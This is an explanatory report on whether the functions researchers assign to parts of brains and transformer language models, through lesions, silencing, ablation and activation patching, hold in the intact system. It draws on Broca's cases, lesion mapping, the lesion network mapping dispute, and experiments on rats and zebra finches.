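# Whether the parts of a neural network keep their function in the working whole

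## What it means for a part of a network to have a function

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks explain what a whole system does by assigning functions to its parts. For example, a neuroscientist may hold that one brain area processes faces, and someone who studies a language model may hold that one of its components copies names from earlier in a sentence. This kind of work on artificial networks is called mechanistic interpretability. The evidence in both fields comes largely from recording a part while the system works, or from removing the part and seeing what goes wrong.

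*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) describes a rat that had learned a precise sequence of lever presses. The rat lost this skill when experimenters used a drug to silence its motor cortex, the area of the brain's outer layer most closely tied to movement. They later destroyed the same area, and when they tested the rat ten days afterwards, it had the skill again. Perhaps motor cortex never produced the skill, or perhaps something else had taken over in the meantime. These explanations give motor cortex different functions, and the loss of the skill under the drug is consistent with both.

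In this report, a part's function is what it contributes to a specified behaviour of the whole system. A part's activity can correlate with a behaviour without contributing to it, just as a speedometer needle moves with a car's speed but doesn't affect it. A part can be any unit that an explanation picks out, such as a brain area, a single cell, a component of a language model, or a pattern spread over many components. The open question is whether a function that researchers infer by recording a part, isolating it, or observing the system without it also holds in the intact system, meaning the whole network running normally.

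### Splitting a behaviour and placing the pieces

The philosophers Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering complexity*, gave the strategy for assigning functions to parts its usual name, decomposition and localisation. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, describes how researchers divide the system into physical parts and the task into simpler operations. A localisation is then a hypothesis that a particular part carries out a particular operation. If enough of these hypotheses hold up, together they describe a mechanism, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative*, define as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and the way they fit together.

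The crudest version, direct localisation, assigns a whole capacity to one place, as the phrenologists did and popular accounts still do when they speak of a "centre" for something. Ylikoski objects that even a correct direct localisation explains little, because it identifies where the effect arises but not how that place produces it. Complex localisation keeps splitting the task until the operations are simple enough to match real parts. On this view, a failed localisation is useful because it shows that the researcher split the task wrongly or stopped too early.

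Ylikoski writes that the strategy requires the intrinsic function of each part to be intelligible in isolation. It demands less than its critics often suppose, since an operation may be spread over several places, one part may serve many processes, and the processing need not run in a straight line. Biochemists make the same assumption about parts when they analyse the pieces of a reaction pathway separately and expect the results to explain the behaviour of the whole pathway. The thesis *Decomposing complexity* examines this practice.

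Researchers disagree even about what the parts of an artificial network are. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that the obvious structural units often don't correspond to meaningful roles, so researchers have turned to more abstract or more distributed ones. They also doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and think different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs or understanding how it generalises.

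### When it is safe to study the parts separately

Bechtel and Richardson took their condition for the strategy, near decomposability, from Herbert Simon. A system is nearly decomposable when the interactions inside its subsystems are much stronger than the interactions between them. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained the idea with a building. Its outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions that hardly insulate divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. Several days later, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

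The model is a table of numbers r_ij, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. In Simon's invented case of eight cubicles in three rooms, the rate is 100 between neighbours in the same room, 1 or 2 across a room's wall, and zero between cubicles that share no wall. When the cubicles are grouped by room, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small limit ε. In any system with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. A room's long-run temperature therefore depends on the average temperature next door, but not on which cubicle there is warm.

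In such a building, an engineer could study one room at a time and miss very little. Knocking out a room would hardly disturb the others for hours. In the rat, the order seems to be reversed. Otchy and colleagues interpret their results as showing that suddenly silencing motor cortex disturbed other circuits at once, and that the disturbance faded over days.

Simon knew that very few imaginable systems meet this condition, but he thought that many natural ones do, and he argued that evolution favours them because complex things arise much faster from stable sub-assemblies. He also allowed that the world may seem to come in neat layers of parts only because we cannot understand whatever does not. Ylikoski is more optimistic, since most biological systems have so far proved decomposable enough for the strategy of localization and decomposition to work, but he thinks only repeated attempts can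 settle whether it works for cognition. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, think that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both parts of it, a claim close to the holist view that only the whole explains.

### Four questions to ask of a part

A claim that a part has a function bundles together several claims that different experiments test. It helps to keep four questions apart.

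*Stability* concerns whether the part plays the same role under other conditions, such as a different task, input, or chemical state of the tissue. *Removal* concerns what fails without the part. *Isolation* concerns what the part can do when the rest of the system is absent or supplies nothing useful. *Prediction* concerns whether a description of the part lets a researcher forecast what the intact system will do, preferably in cases not used to develop the description.

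The answers can differ even in very simple machines. Removing the fuse from a lamp puts the light out, so the fuse looks essential. But the fuse gives no light on its own. A good description of it lets us predict what happens in a power surge, but not the colour of the light. Someone who knew only the removal result might well call the fuse the source of the light.

### What damage can show

The first removal experiments were done on brains, so describing them requires a few terms from neuroscience. A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other neurons. Excitatory neurons make the cells that receive their pulses more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. An area is a region of tissue that anatomists mark off by its structure and connections. A lesion is permanent damage to tissue, whether accidental or experimental. An inactivation silences tissue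 temporarily with a drug, light or cooling.

Researchers typically begin by finding that activity in an area correlates with behaviour, according to the primer *Methods matter*. To show a causal link, they then have to interfere with the area. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, most studies interfere with one element at a time and conclude that element i contributes to behaviour X if disrupting i impairs X.

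A lesion that impairs everything reveals little about any particular function, so neuropsychologists look for dissociations. In a single dissociation, damage to area A impairs task 1 and spares task 2. This is weak evidence of separate functions because task 1 may be harder, so any damage might impair it first. A single dissociation also does not show that the tasks are independent. An office machine with a broken scanner can print but cannot copy, yet copying still depends on the printer. A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which damage to area B impairs task 2 and spares task 1. If one machine can scan but not print and another can print but not scan, this is good evidence that scanning and printing rely on at least partly separate machinery. A difference in difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because the harder task would be impaired first in both cases.

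Even a double dissociation leaves open what each area contributed before the damage. The behaviour of a system made up of a part A and the rest, R, can be written f(A, R). Ideally, one would find A's contribution by comparing f(A, R) with f(nothing, R), where the rest works exactly as before. But the experimenter observes f(nothing, R′), where R′ is the rest as it behaves after losing A, and has to infer A's function from that. The experiment exaggerates A's contribution if the loss has disrupted the rest, and understates it if the rest has compensated.

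The difference between R and R′ can be large. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* describes an experiment that used light to silence excitatory neurons at one site in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. The target fell quiet, but responses in the surrounding tissue became unstable. Some neurons around the target fell silent, others responded more strongly than before, and some did a mixture of both. Effects can also spread much further. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, researchers silenced motor cortex in the left hemisphere and then recorded 293 neurons in premotor areas on both sides of the brain. Firing rates rose in some cells and fell in others. A few cells stopped firing during movements, while others that had been nearly quiet began to fire in large bursts. This mixture is unsurprising, since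 silencing a cell that inhibits others lets them fire more.

An off-target effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because a manipulation disturbs parts other than its target. It need not look like disorder. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* raises the possibility that a manipulation shifts the animal's thresholds for attention or perception, so that a behaviour may vanish even though the parts that produce it still work. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, warn that manipulation experiments are hardest to interpret when a function is spread over a large network.

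### Removing a part of a transformer

The problem with R′ persists in artificial networks, even though they seem to be much better subjects. Their connections stay fixed during an experiment, they don't heal after damage, and a researcher can run the same input twice and record every number.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This list is called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from other tokens to the current one, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token's list separately. Each head or block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so later parts work on the sum of everything earlier parts have added. At the end, the model converts the list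 into logits, one score for every token that could come next, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

Ablating a part means replacing its output during a run. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so researchers have to choose a replacement. The three common choices are zero ablation, which sets the output to zero; mean ablation, which sets it to the part's average output over many inputs; and resample ablation, which uses the part's output on another input.

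The choice between zero and mean ablation matters because part of a component's output may stay constant while the rest varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a head's output on input x as an average μ plus a deviation δ(x). Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only δ(x). *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) takes an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the stream whatever the text. The later layers have learned to work with that 100, so zeroing the head could wreck the model's performance. The head would then seem vital for processing information, although it ignores its input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) traces the risk to the shared stream, because zeroing a part that is irrelevant to a task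 can push relevant parts in higher layers outside their normal range.

In pilot tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The researchers therefore used zero ablation, and took a large effect as evidence only that the model needed the heads when tested by complete removal.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage the replacement value itself causes, either because later parts respond as if the input were different or because they receive a combination of values that did not occur in training. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant a* that harms performance on the task least. Like the three common replacements, a* carries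 no information about the particular input, so any harm another replacement does beyond that of a* must be spoofing.

One test of optimal ablation used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 33 percent of that under mean ablation and 18 percent of that under resampling. So on this task, most of the harm that the usual methods attribute to removing a typical part comes from what the experimenter put in its place. Because optimal ablation replaces the part with a constant tuned to the task, the low figures are a lower bound on what the part contributes and may understate it. Still, the parallel with the silenced brain area is close.

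Activation patching gives finer control than zeroing a part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one part with its saved value, and checks how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". The researcher then repeats the test on the other parts. Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so a shift suggests that the overwritten part deals with which landmark it is. Zeroing the part could also disturb how the model handles English or locations in general.

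Patching also works in two directions. Copying activity from a wrong run into a right one tests whether a part is necessary for the right answer, while copying from a right run into a wrong one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore it. These tests can give opposite results. Suppose part C receives signals from parts A and B. If C gives the right answer only when both signals are right, spoiling either A or B ruins the answer, but restoring just one of them in a run where both are spoiled doesn't bring it back. If C needs only one right signal, spoiling A alone has no effect because B still sends the right signal, but restoring A alone in a run where both are spoiled brings the answer back.

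A researcher who removed parts one at a time would therefore overlook both A and B when either is enough on its own. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early, much-cited experiment from 2019, in which Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little. Some of those heads may do nothing useful, while others may have seemed unimportant because another head could do the same work.

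A part can be "sufficient" in the patching sense without being able to do its job alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by producing a high logit for "Prize". Copying that neuron's activity into a run on random words restores "Prize", but the activity comes from the earlier run, where the head had already copied "Nobel".

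A harsher test of isolation keeps only the parts that supposedly produce a prediction and replaces everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* reports this test and a test of necessity for the same components of one model. The necessity scores were similar across replacements, at 81 percent with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values. When the researchers kept only those components, 33 percent of predictions survived with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values.

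## Reading functions from human brain damage

### Broca's two patients

In 1861, the Paris surgeon Paul Broca examined Leborgne, a 51-year-old man who answered every question with the syllable "tan". Leborgne died a few days later, and at the autopsy Broca found damage on the surface of his left frontal lobe. Within months Broca had a second patient, the 84-year-old Lelong, who could say only five words after a stroke. Lelong's brain had damage in roughly the same place. Broca concluded that speech seems to depend on the third frontal convolution, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe. Anatomists now call this fold the inferior frontal gyrus, and its rear part Broca's area.

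Broca wanted to preserve the two brains for a museum, so he never cut them open to see how deep the damage went. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues scanned them with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for *Paul Broca's historic cases* (2007). Leborgne's lesion had destroyed the whole insula, a region of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. It had also destroyed the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a long bundle of fibres that links the frontal lobe with regions further back. Even on the surface, the worst frontal damage lay in front of what is now called Broca's area. Lelong's stroke had reached only the rear part of that area, but he also had small lesions in the fibre bundle, and his whole brain had shrunk, probably from dementia.

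The scans leave several explanations of the lost speech open. Both men had damage to part of the inferior frontal gyrus and to the fibre bundle, and cutting the fibres might disrupt speech even if the frontal tissue were healthy. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, Leborgne had been mute for about 21 years when he died, and had become paralysed on his right side during that time. Some of the damage Broca saw may have come after the loss of speech. Dronkers and colleagues also cite later studies of patients with Broca's aphasia, the speech disorder that takes its name from these cases, whose large lesions did not necessarily include Broca's area.

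The problem with the fibres is general. Thiebaut de Schotten, Foulon and Nachev (2020), in *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour*, point out that a lesion also disconnects areas outside it, which can't function without their input or output. They mapped the disconnections that 1,333 stroke lesions would cause and found that these fall into highly stereotyped patterns, so irrelevant damage is unlikely to average out over many patients.

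### Comparing hundreds of lesions

The usual way to combine data from many patients is voxel-by-voxel lesion mapping. Researchers align the brain scans to a standard brain and divide that brain into small cubes called voxels. At each voxel, a statistical test compares how often patients with and without a given deficit have damage there. Researchers then infer that the impaired function is located in the voxels where the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

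Each test ignores damage everywhere else, which is safe only if damage at one voxel is independent of damage at others. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, argue that strokes break this assumption, because a blocked artery harms whatever tissue it supplies. Suppose that any damage to area A abolishes speech and that area B has nothing to do with speech. Five patients have lesions in the front half of A and five in the back half. One artery supplies both areas, so all ten also have damage in B. The analysis will favour B, because all ten patients who cannot speak have damage there, while any given voxel in A is damaged in only five of them.

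Measuring the error in practice requires knowing a function's true location, which is what lesion mapping is supposed to find. Mah and colleagues avoided this problem by combining real lesions with invented deficits. They took scans of 581 stroke patients, picked one voxel, and labelled a patient as impaired if the lesion covered it. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the resulting cluster. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels, each damaged in at least four patients.

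The average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors also ran in consistent directions that followed the blood vessels, for example from the cortex into the white matter beneath it. Because the errors are consistent, neither adding patients nor repeating the study in a second laboratory removes them.

A single critical voxel is not very realistic, so Mah and colleagues also tried whole Brodmann areas, the numbered regions of a standard map of the cortex. A patient now had a 90 percent chance of a deficit if the lesion covered at least a fifth of the area. The average error hardly changed, at 15.9 millimetres.

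Mah and colleagues then let damage to either area 44 in the frontal lobe or area 39 in the parietal lobe cause the deficit. Both are candidate sites for spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. The analysis centred the function in the superior temporal gyrus, which is in neither area. An earlier study of real patients had identified that gyrus as the site of neglect. That study could have obtained its result even if the gyrus had nothing to do with neglect, though Mah and colleagues don't claim to know where neglect arises.

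Their remedy is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, to predict the invented deficit from the whole pattern of damage at once. In the neglect example, it correctly identified about 80 percent of the impaired cases and 97 percent of the others, and the voxels that most influenced its predictions lay in the two true areas. The method needs hundreds or thousands of patients, and it might not work for five areas even though it worked for two. If an irrelevant voxel happens to correlate with the deficit more strongly than the relevant ones do, no analysis of the same data can correct the error.

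Moore, Rorden and colleagues ran 384,780 simulated analyses on scans from 959 stroke survivors and found that the results depended heavily on the analyst's settings (*Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses*).

### How a double dissociation can mislead

Dissociations are hard to interpret when the rest of the brain changes after a lesion, for example when distant areas become less active or the patient recovers. But they can mislead even if the rest of the brain doesn't change.

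Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to a network modelled on the connections between the cortex and the thalamus. They then used neuropsychologists' usual methods to infer what each part did from the simulated deficits. Every kind of inference they tried, including double dissociation, readily led them to assign functions to the wrong parts.

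An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose part C sets how alert a person is, and its activity is normally 5. Noticing a faint sound requires activity of at least 4, and ignoring distractions requires activity of at most 6. Area A raises C's activity by 3, and area B lowers it by 3. Without A, the activity falls to 2, so the person misses faint sounds but still ignores distractions. Without B, it rises to 8, so the person hears faint sounds but can't ignore distractions.

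Both abilities depend on C, which A and B only adjust. Yet this is a perfect double dissociation, and the standard conclusion would be that A detects sounds and B suppresses distractions. Oddly, a person who lost both A and B would regain both abilities, because the activity would return to 5.

Real brains sometimes recover in this way. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and a second lesion in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, on the opposite side partly restores it. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell reproduced such paradoxical effects in models of the brain systems that turn an animal towards a stimulus, and their analysis again showed why single and double dissociations are unreliable.

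### Sharing out the credit between areas

Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, one can infer what each area contributes only by observing every combination of intact and damaged areas. A researcher who has all these results still needs a rule for dividing the credit among the areas. Zavaglia and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

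Let v(S) be how well the system performs when only the areas in the set S are intact. Imagine starting with every area damaged and restoring them one at a time. Each area gets credit for the improvement at the moment of its return. Since this depends on the order, the Shapley value averages over all the orders. For n areas, the value of area i is

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

where R runs over all n! orders and Sᵢ(R) is the set of areas that come before i in the order R.

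Two hypothetical brains each have areas A and B, and performance on a task is either 1 (normal) or 0 (absent). In the first brain either area alone is enough for the task, and in the second both are necessary.

| | Either area is enough | Both areas are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with A and B intact | 1 | 1 |
| Performance with only A intact | 1 | 0 |
| Performance with only B intact | 1 | 0 |
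| Performance with neither intact | 0 | 0 |
| Loss after a single lesion | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each area | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Single lesions give absurd totals. The two areas' contributions add up to zero in the first brain, where either area is enough, and to twice the full performance in the second, where both are necessary. Shapley values always add up to the full performance. In the first brain, the area restored first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. In the second, the area restored first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1. Each area comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is 1/2 in either brain.

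But this means we cannot tell the two brains apart by their Shapley values, although they work in opposite ways. We need the interaction to distinguish them, v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), which measures how much the areas achieve together beyond what they achieve separately. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either area is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are necessary.

The first brain is a simple case of what neuroscientists call degeneracy, where different systems can produce the same behaviour. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, recall that researchers once hoped to combine lesion studies, which would identify the necessary areas, with brain imaging, which would identify the sufficient ones. Degeneracy undermined that hope, because there may be no area that is both necessary and sufficient.

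The practical difficulty is the number of combinations. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations of damaged and intact regions. Their 148 stroke patients supplied only 77 cases for the left hemisphere and 72 for the right, so they trained a program on these cases to predict the score for every combination. At least 179 of the 256 scores for the left hemisphere are therefore predictions for patterns of damage that no patient in the study had.

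The kind of program also matters. Zavaglia and colleagues recommend a linear one. If such a program just adds a fixed deficit for each damaged region, the interaction between any two regions will be zero, whatever the brain is like, so the program would miss what distinguishes the two brains in the table. Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, have since applied the Shapley approach to movement problems.

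Simulated networks are easier to study because a researcher can lesion any combination of regions. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* uses simulated lesions and samples 1,000 random lesion orders for each region instead of testing every order.

### Assigning symptoms to networks

Lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. Lesion network mapping, which Michael Fox and others introduced in 2015, starts from the idea that such lesions may all disrupt one network. *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's three steps in detail.

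The researcher first marks each patient's lesion on a standard brain, then uses scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest to measure how closely activity at the lesion's location correlates with activity everywhere else in their brains. These correlations, known as functional connectivity, form a map for each patient. Finally, the researcher combines the maps, for example by averaging them or by keeping the places that connect to at least 75 percent of the lesions. In some versions, the researcher also weights each map by the severity of the patient's symptoms.

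The method uses the brain connections of healthy people to infer which areas a patient's lesion has affected. It never measures how the rest of the patient's brain behaves after the damage.

Van den Heuvel noticed a problem in December 2024, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. He had begun to apply the method to schizophrenia, and saw that a published network for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression. His group then reduced the procedure to a short formula. Let C be a table in which row i lists the functional connectivity of region i with every region. Let m_s represent the lesion of patient s, with a 1 for the damaged region and zeros elsewhere, or equal shares if the lesion covers several regions. Multiplying m_s by C picks out the rows for the damaged regions. Apart from a constant factor, the group map is

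Σ_s (m_s × C) = (Σ_s m_s) × C

The two sides are equal because C is the same for every patient. The average map therefore depends only on how much damage each region suffered across the group, not on which regions each patient lost together. For example, ten patients may have lost an ability that depends on areas A and B. If either area is enough for it, all ten must have lost both. If both areas are necessary, five might have lost only A and five only B, but the average map would be exactly the same.

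The formula also explains why maps for different disorders look alike. If lesions are scattered evenly over the brain, the sum includes every row of C about equally often. The result is the total of each column. This total, called the region's degree, reflects how strongly the region connects with the rest of the brain and does not depend on the disorder. In simulations, sets of only 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical size for such studies, produced maps whose correlation with degree was above 0.62.

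### What the published maps have in common

Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 maps from 72 studies and found that 78 correlated significantly with degree. Some unrelated conditions had very similar maps. For example, the maps for amnesia and psychosis had a correlation of 0.80. The group also took lesions that disrupt people's sense of controlling their own actions and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original map.

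Some of these figures are weaker evidence than others. The average correlation between the 102 maps, ignoring sign, was 0.40. Two maps that correlate at 0.40 share only 16 percent of their variation, so a typical pair is far from identical. The group also found that nine basic properties of C explain 93 percent of the variation within the maps, and concluded that the maps contain no substantive information beyond these properties. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because disorders could still differ in how they combine the nine properties, just as the colours on a screen differ even though all are mixed from red, green and blue.

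Of the 78 maps with available lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from those produced by randomly generated lesions, even by a lenient standard. However, many of the studies had few patients, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

### The dispute over specificity

Fox and Shan Siddiqi, a psychiatrist who has used the method in more than 30 papers, reject the criticism. Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Siddiqi had similar doubts when he first encountered the method in 2018, but that it kept giving results specific to each condition despite his efforts to make it fail. He and Fox posted a re-analysis of their data in February 2026 and concluded that the method is sound.

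They argue mainly that careful studies already include a specificity test, which compares the maps of patients who have the symptom with maps of patients who have other symptoms. Any pattern that appears in every map should cancel out, leaving only what is particular to the symptom. Siddiqi says that van den Heuvel's group didn't apply such a test. Fox concedes that he and his colleagues had never published clear instructions for the whole analysis, and that readers could easily miss the importance of the specificity test.

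Van den Heuvel doesn't think more testing can help, because every map still comes from the same table. His group's paper does examine the specificity test. Since a mixed set of lesions produces a map close to degree, the test measures how far a map departs from degree rather than from zero. This seems reasonable, and Siddiqi and Fox have the stronger argument on this point.

But regions can pass the specificity test for the wrong reason. Van den Heuvel's group used about 500,000 simulated lesions, not linked to any symptom, and varied how much the lesions in a set overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an average overlap of only 0.16, 64 percent of the sets produced regions that passed both the specificity test and the usual test for a shared connection. Passing both tests may therefore show only that the lesions cluster. Real strokes cluster because of the blood vessels, whether or not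 the tissue they destroy is related to the symptom.

Other researchers take positions in between. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, told Askham that the critique raised important concerns but did not show conclusively that the maps lack information about particular conditions. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, has also found that maps for unrelated conditions converge, and thinks the shared pattern may be interesting in itself. Van den Heuvel's group had already warned against interpreting the pattern as a network that underlies many disorders. They obtained similar maps after shuffling the connections in C while preserving each region's degree, so the arithmetic alone can produce the pattern.

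In May 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They move the lesions to random places 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and amount of overlap. A region counts only if more of the real lesions connect to it than expected from the random ones. This controls for clustering itself and makes it harder for regions that connect to nearly everything to count.

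Regions passed the test for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering. None passed for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or for randomly generated lesions. So the method can distinguish at least some symptoms from chance, and it can return no region when there is none to find. The migraine result is harder to interpret because that dataset had only 11 locations. The success with visual deficits is less impressive because lesions that impair sight often lie in the visual system. The random lesions also do not follow the blood vessels, so the test may not rule out the bias that Mah and colleagues measured. The work is a preprint, and several of its authors declare interests in companies.

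Cui and colleagues also compared patients who are unaware of their paralysis with patients who are unaware of their blindness. After they removed what the two groups' maps had in common, what remained was mainly in the motor system for paralysis and the visual system for blindness. Comparing related symptoms is more informative than comparing one symptom with a mixture of everything else.

None of these tests shows whether a map can predict what will happen to a patient. Váša points to a 2020 study in which lesion network mapping failed to predict stroke patients' deficits. Fox told The Transmitter that the most important test is whether the method helps patients, and several clinical trials are now using its maps to choose where to stimulate the brain. A good outcome would justify the treatment, but it wouldn't show that a map is specific to depression, say, because stimulating a highly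 connected region might help with many disorders. To show that, a trial would have to compare the map's target with one from another disorder's map.

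## Silencing a brain area and destroying it: rats, zebra finches and mice

Neurologists usually examine a stroke patient's lesion after it has happened, and they can't undo it. With an animal, an experimenter can silence an area for an hour, let it recover, destroy it later and compare the results. The two methods can have opposite effects. *Methods matter* gives a human example from the frontal eye fields, areas of cortex that help to control eye movements. Patients with permanent damage there are worse at holding back eye movements, but people are better at it when researchers briefly disrupt these areas with magnetic pulses.

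Otchy and colleagues compared temporarily silencing brain areas with destroying them in rats and zebra finches. They chose areas that earlier lesion studies had found unnecessary for the behaviour, so any loss of the behaviour during silencing would need an explanation other than the area being necessary for it.

### Motor cortex and the lever

The rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, with 700 milliseconds between the presses. Each rat learned a precise, repeatable sequence of paw movements that produced the right delay. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into the motor cortex that controls the preferred paw in five trained rats. The rats produced far fewer intervals within 20 percent of the target, and their paws followed irregular paths. Saline injections had no such effect. Two of the rats later received larger doses and then made only a few single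 presses and earned no water.

Most of the lesion results come from an earlier study by the same laboratory, in which rats still had the skill when the researchers first tested them, five to ten days after destroying motor cortex. Of the five rats, only the one described earlier had both treatments. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, accidentally damaged that rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, then decided to destroy the region completely to see what happened.

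The amount of tissue can't explain why silencing motor cortex did more harm than removing it. The lesions destroyed more than 23 cubic millimetres of cortex, and the researchers estimate that the drug silenced much less.

Too much activity was also harmful. In another five rats, the researchers gave neurons in motor cortex a protein that makes them fire when exposed to light, and switched on a light at the first lever press. One second of light disrupted the skill, and so did 50 milliseconds in the three rats that received the shorter pulse. Neither pulse made a resting rat move. Motor cortex sends signals to many structures deeper in the brain, and Otchy and colleagues suggest that a sudden increase or decrease in these signals disrupts the circuit that produces the presses. They couldn't record from that circuit because nobody had yet identified it in the rat, so they turned to zebra finches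 to see what happens downstream.

### Nif and the song

A male zebra finch learns one courtship song and sings it for life. The main part of the song is the motif, a fixed sequence of a few distinct sounds called syllables. The bird can't sing the motif without a brain area called HVC. Another area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC.

Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds did not sing for the first day, and when they resumed two days after surgery, their syllables sounded much as they had before. In five other birds, they silenced Nif on both sides with muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become variable and unstructured, like the babbling of young finches. The durations of their syllables resembled those of birds that had lost HVC.

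To check whether the drug had leaked into HVC, the researchers injected the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song stayed normal. In two birds, a third of the dose inside Nif was enough to ruin the song. In an earlier study, silencing Nif in adult birds had no obvious effect on song, but Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative because the amount of drug those birds received is uncertain.

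To see HVC's reaction directly, they implanted recording electrodes in HVC and a stimulating electrode at Nif, then destroyed Nif with an electric current while the bird was free to move and sing. They did this in eleven birds, on only one side of the brain. The main results come from the four birds in which the current destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif.

HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours, the time it took to regain roughly two thirds of the loss. The birds began singing again after 1.3 hours on average. Some of their early songs were unrecognisable, and even when the motif could be recognised, the pattern of HVC activity during it was very different from the original, though consistent from one song to the next. By the second day the song was reliably back to its old form, and by the third the HVC pattern differed from the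 original by no more than recordings normally drift.

The loss of input from Nif is a likelier cause of the change in HVC activity than a direct effect of the current on HVC. The electrodes missed Nif to varying degrees, so the eleven birds lost anywhere from none of it to all of it. The more of Nif a bird lost, the less its HVC activity resembled the original pattern, with a correlation of −0.91.

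### Recovery without practice

New learning probably doesn't explain how the rats and finches recovered their skills. Recovery after brain damage is usually attributed to other circuits learning to do the lost part's job, which takes practice. Experimenters can't stop an animal from practising walking or seeing. But the rats with lesions couldn't practise pressing the lever, because they had no access to the task until their first test, and the finches with lesions on both sides hadn't sung for two days. In both species the skill also came back with its individual quirks, which new learning would be unlikely to reproduce.

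The evidence from inside HVC is weaker on this point, because the four birds with recordings sang within hours of losing Nif on one side and so practised while HVC recovered. The pattern of activity returned mostly overnight, between the last song of one day and the first of the next. This is some evidence against practice causing the recovery, although sleep might also consolidate what a bird practises by day.

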